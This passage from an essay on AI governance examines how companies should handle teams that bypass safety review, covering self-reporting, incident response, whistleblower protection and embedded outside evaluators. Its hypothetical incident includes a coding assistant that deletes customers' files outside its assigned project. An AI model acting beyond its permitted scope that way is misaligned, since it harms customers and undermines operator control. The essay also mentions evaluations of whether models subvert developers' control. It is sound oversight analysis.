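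The most obvious way to abuse a reduced penalty for self-reporting is to launch without review, report it the next day, and leave the product running while reviewers catch up. The team then avoids the whole delay. So self-reporting should reduce the penalty but never replace the review, and the feature should be switched off until reviewers approve it. Teams also should not get the reduction once an investigation has started, because by then they are only admitting what the company is about to discover.

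Honest mistakes need a more generous scheme, and aviation has had one since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier and had told their company, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA then arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect confidential reports of such incidents.

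A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the identifying details and returns a dated receipt. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports, which shows that people will use such a scheme, but not how many violations go unreported.

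The time limit and the exclusion of deliberate violations would suit an AI company well. They would protect the team lead who misread "account" and shipped the invitation button, but not the team that logged automatic email replies as a settings change. Anonymity is harder to copy because a safety team has to know which feature to switch off, whereas NASA can warn pilots about a confusing approach without saying who flew it. Someone outside the company could identify the feature without naming the person who reported it, but in a team of six, colleagues may guess who it was.

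### Responding to a bypass

When a company discovers a bypass, it should contain the work, review it, find out why the team skipped review, and fix the review gate before it assigns blame or decides on consequences. The product may be hurting someone now, and other teams may be using the same loophole.

Suppose an AI developer sells a coding assistant. One team lets the assistant run commands on customers' servers, but describes the change as "improved debugging" when asking for an exemption from safety review. A reviewer grants it. Three weeks later, another reviewer checks a random sample of exemptions and discovers what the assistant can now do. By then, about 2,000 customers have the feature.

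The company's incident lead switches off the new ability that afternoon and leaves the rest of the assistant running. Before the shutdown, engineers check for commands in progress, since stopping a database repair halfway could do more damage than letting it finish. They also save the logs, the flag history and the team's planning documents before anyone can change or delete them. A lawyer checks whether the company has to notify a regulator. These steps can all happen the same day because none of them requires establishing guilt.

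The late review has to cover harm that has already happened as well as the feature's future. Reviewers start reading the logs at once and find that the assistant deleted three customers' files outside the project it was working on. The company tells those customers and helps them restore the files. The decision about switching the feature on again goes through the ordinary queue, because if bypassed work went to the front, skipping review would become the fastest way to get reviewed. The reviewers should use the three weeks of logs as evidence, but the fact that customers have started to like the feature isn't a reason to approve it.

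Someone from outside both teams then investigates the cause, since slow reviews might have contributed to the bypass. The investigator builds a timeline from the records before interviewing anyone, and tells each person at the start of the interview that the findings could lead to consequences. People would speak more frankly if they were promised immunity, but the company might not be able to keep that promise.

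The cause could be ignorance, friction, concealment or a combination of these. The team's lead knew the rule, having submitted a similar tool in the spring and waited seven weeks for an answer. The lead had told the division's director in a message that they would "lose the quarter" if the form mentioned commands, and the director had replied with a thumbs-up. Two new engineers had seen the exemption and reasonably assumed the matter was settled. So the engineers were ignorant of the problem, while the lead concealed the commands to avoid the friction of review.

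Each of these needs a different fix. The company changes its release system to compare the assistant's permissions with the last reviewed version, so a vague description can no longer hide new permissions. It searches old exemptions for the same gap and finds it in two more. It also introduces a short review for tools that run commands only on an isolated copy of a customer's server, because a seven-week wait will tempt the next team to avoid review too. If the lead had simply misunderstood the rule, clearer wording and a short explanation would have been enough.

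The company decides on consequences only after this. The lead loses the authority to release software for six months, and the launch doesn't count towards anyone's bonus. The director's penalty should be at least as heavy, because the director approved the false description and had more power to prevent it. If the company punishes only the lead, other directors will learn to give their approval verbally so that there is no record. The new engineers get no penalty, and the head of the safety team has to explain the seven-week queue. The company tells all staff what happened and what changed as a result, without naming the engineers.

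### When the person responsible outranks the reviewer

This procedure assumes that somebody can switch off the feature and punish the director. If the chief executive ordered the launch, the incident lead may be unwilling to stop it, and the investigator may report to the person under investigation.

Reviewers need a way to reach the board that executives can't block. The head of safety could meet a committee of the board every quarter without executives present, and report the coverage rate and a list of every override. The committee should also have to approve the head of safety's dismissal. Directors can then check a claimed approval with the person who supposedly gave it, as Toner and Murati did. None of this works if the directors get all their information from the chief executive or lack the time or expertise to follow up.

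Staff must also believe they can speak up safely. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang had needed that access for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

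OpenAI denied retaliating. It said all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence, and a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. But the researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A company could reduce this effect by having a board committee approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, and by giving that person written reasons.

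### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. A launch that skips an AI company's voluntary review may be dangerous without being illegal, so an employee who reports it to the government could have no clear protection.

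California's SB 53 goes further. It protects staff who report violations of the law itself, so reporting a bypass that breaks a developer's published safety framework could qualify even if nobody gets hurt. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects other safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. These protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations.

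SB 53 also requires large developers to give those safety employees an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. With a similar channel, an employee could have reported Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India to directors without knowing one personally.

Congress was considering broader protection in the summer of 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal had become law when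 Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They support both but argue that significant gaps would remain.

Even a strong anti-retaliation law mostly helps after the fact. An employee who wins a retaliation case two years later has still lost the job, and many people will decide that reporting an unreviewed launch isn't worth that risk. Companies therefore also need people inside whose careers don't depend on the company.

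### Outside evaluators and what they can see

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents (Amodei, quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That would include checking whether teams bypass safety review.

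Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

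METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to say this and to describe what was missing. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

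The reason is plausible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the race worse. Evidence of a bypass would usually be much less sensitive. A company can disclose that a launch skipped review, and when, without explaining how the model works, so evaluators should ask for the right to publish at least those facts.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges is right that an invited evaluator is much weaker than a bank supervisor with legal powers. But an evaluator that can publish still makes a bypass riskier, and people would notice if Anthropic ended METR's access just after an awkward discovery.

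OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
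| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and it can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). All four projects are about models, training and monitoring, and none has the stated purpose of checking whether OpenAI's launches went through the Safety Advisory Group.

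An assessor might still hear about a bypass, but the rules make this less likely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who wants to report a director's unreviewed launch would presumably give up at that point. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

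OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Confirming statements before publication isn't unreasonable in itself, since an employee's account of a launch may be wrong.

Transluce's terms give it a direct route to OpenAI's board, which is more useful against a bypass by executives. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve it. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. A company that wanted to check its review gate could give an evaluator the same route to the board, along with the deployment log and permission to talk to any employee in private.

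The evaluator would also need a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that people talk about auditing AI companies even though the companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A claim such as "our model is unlikely to deceive us" is very hard to verify because nobody has a settled way to test it. A coverage rate is much easier to verify. If a company states that reviewers saw 88 percent of in-scope launches last year, an evaluator with the logs can draw a new sample of exemptions and check whether the figure is roughly right.
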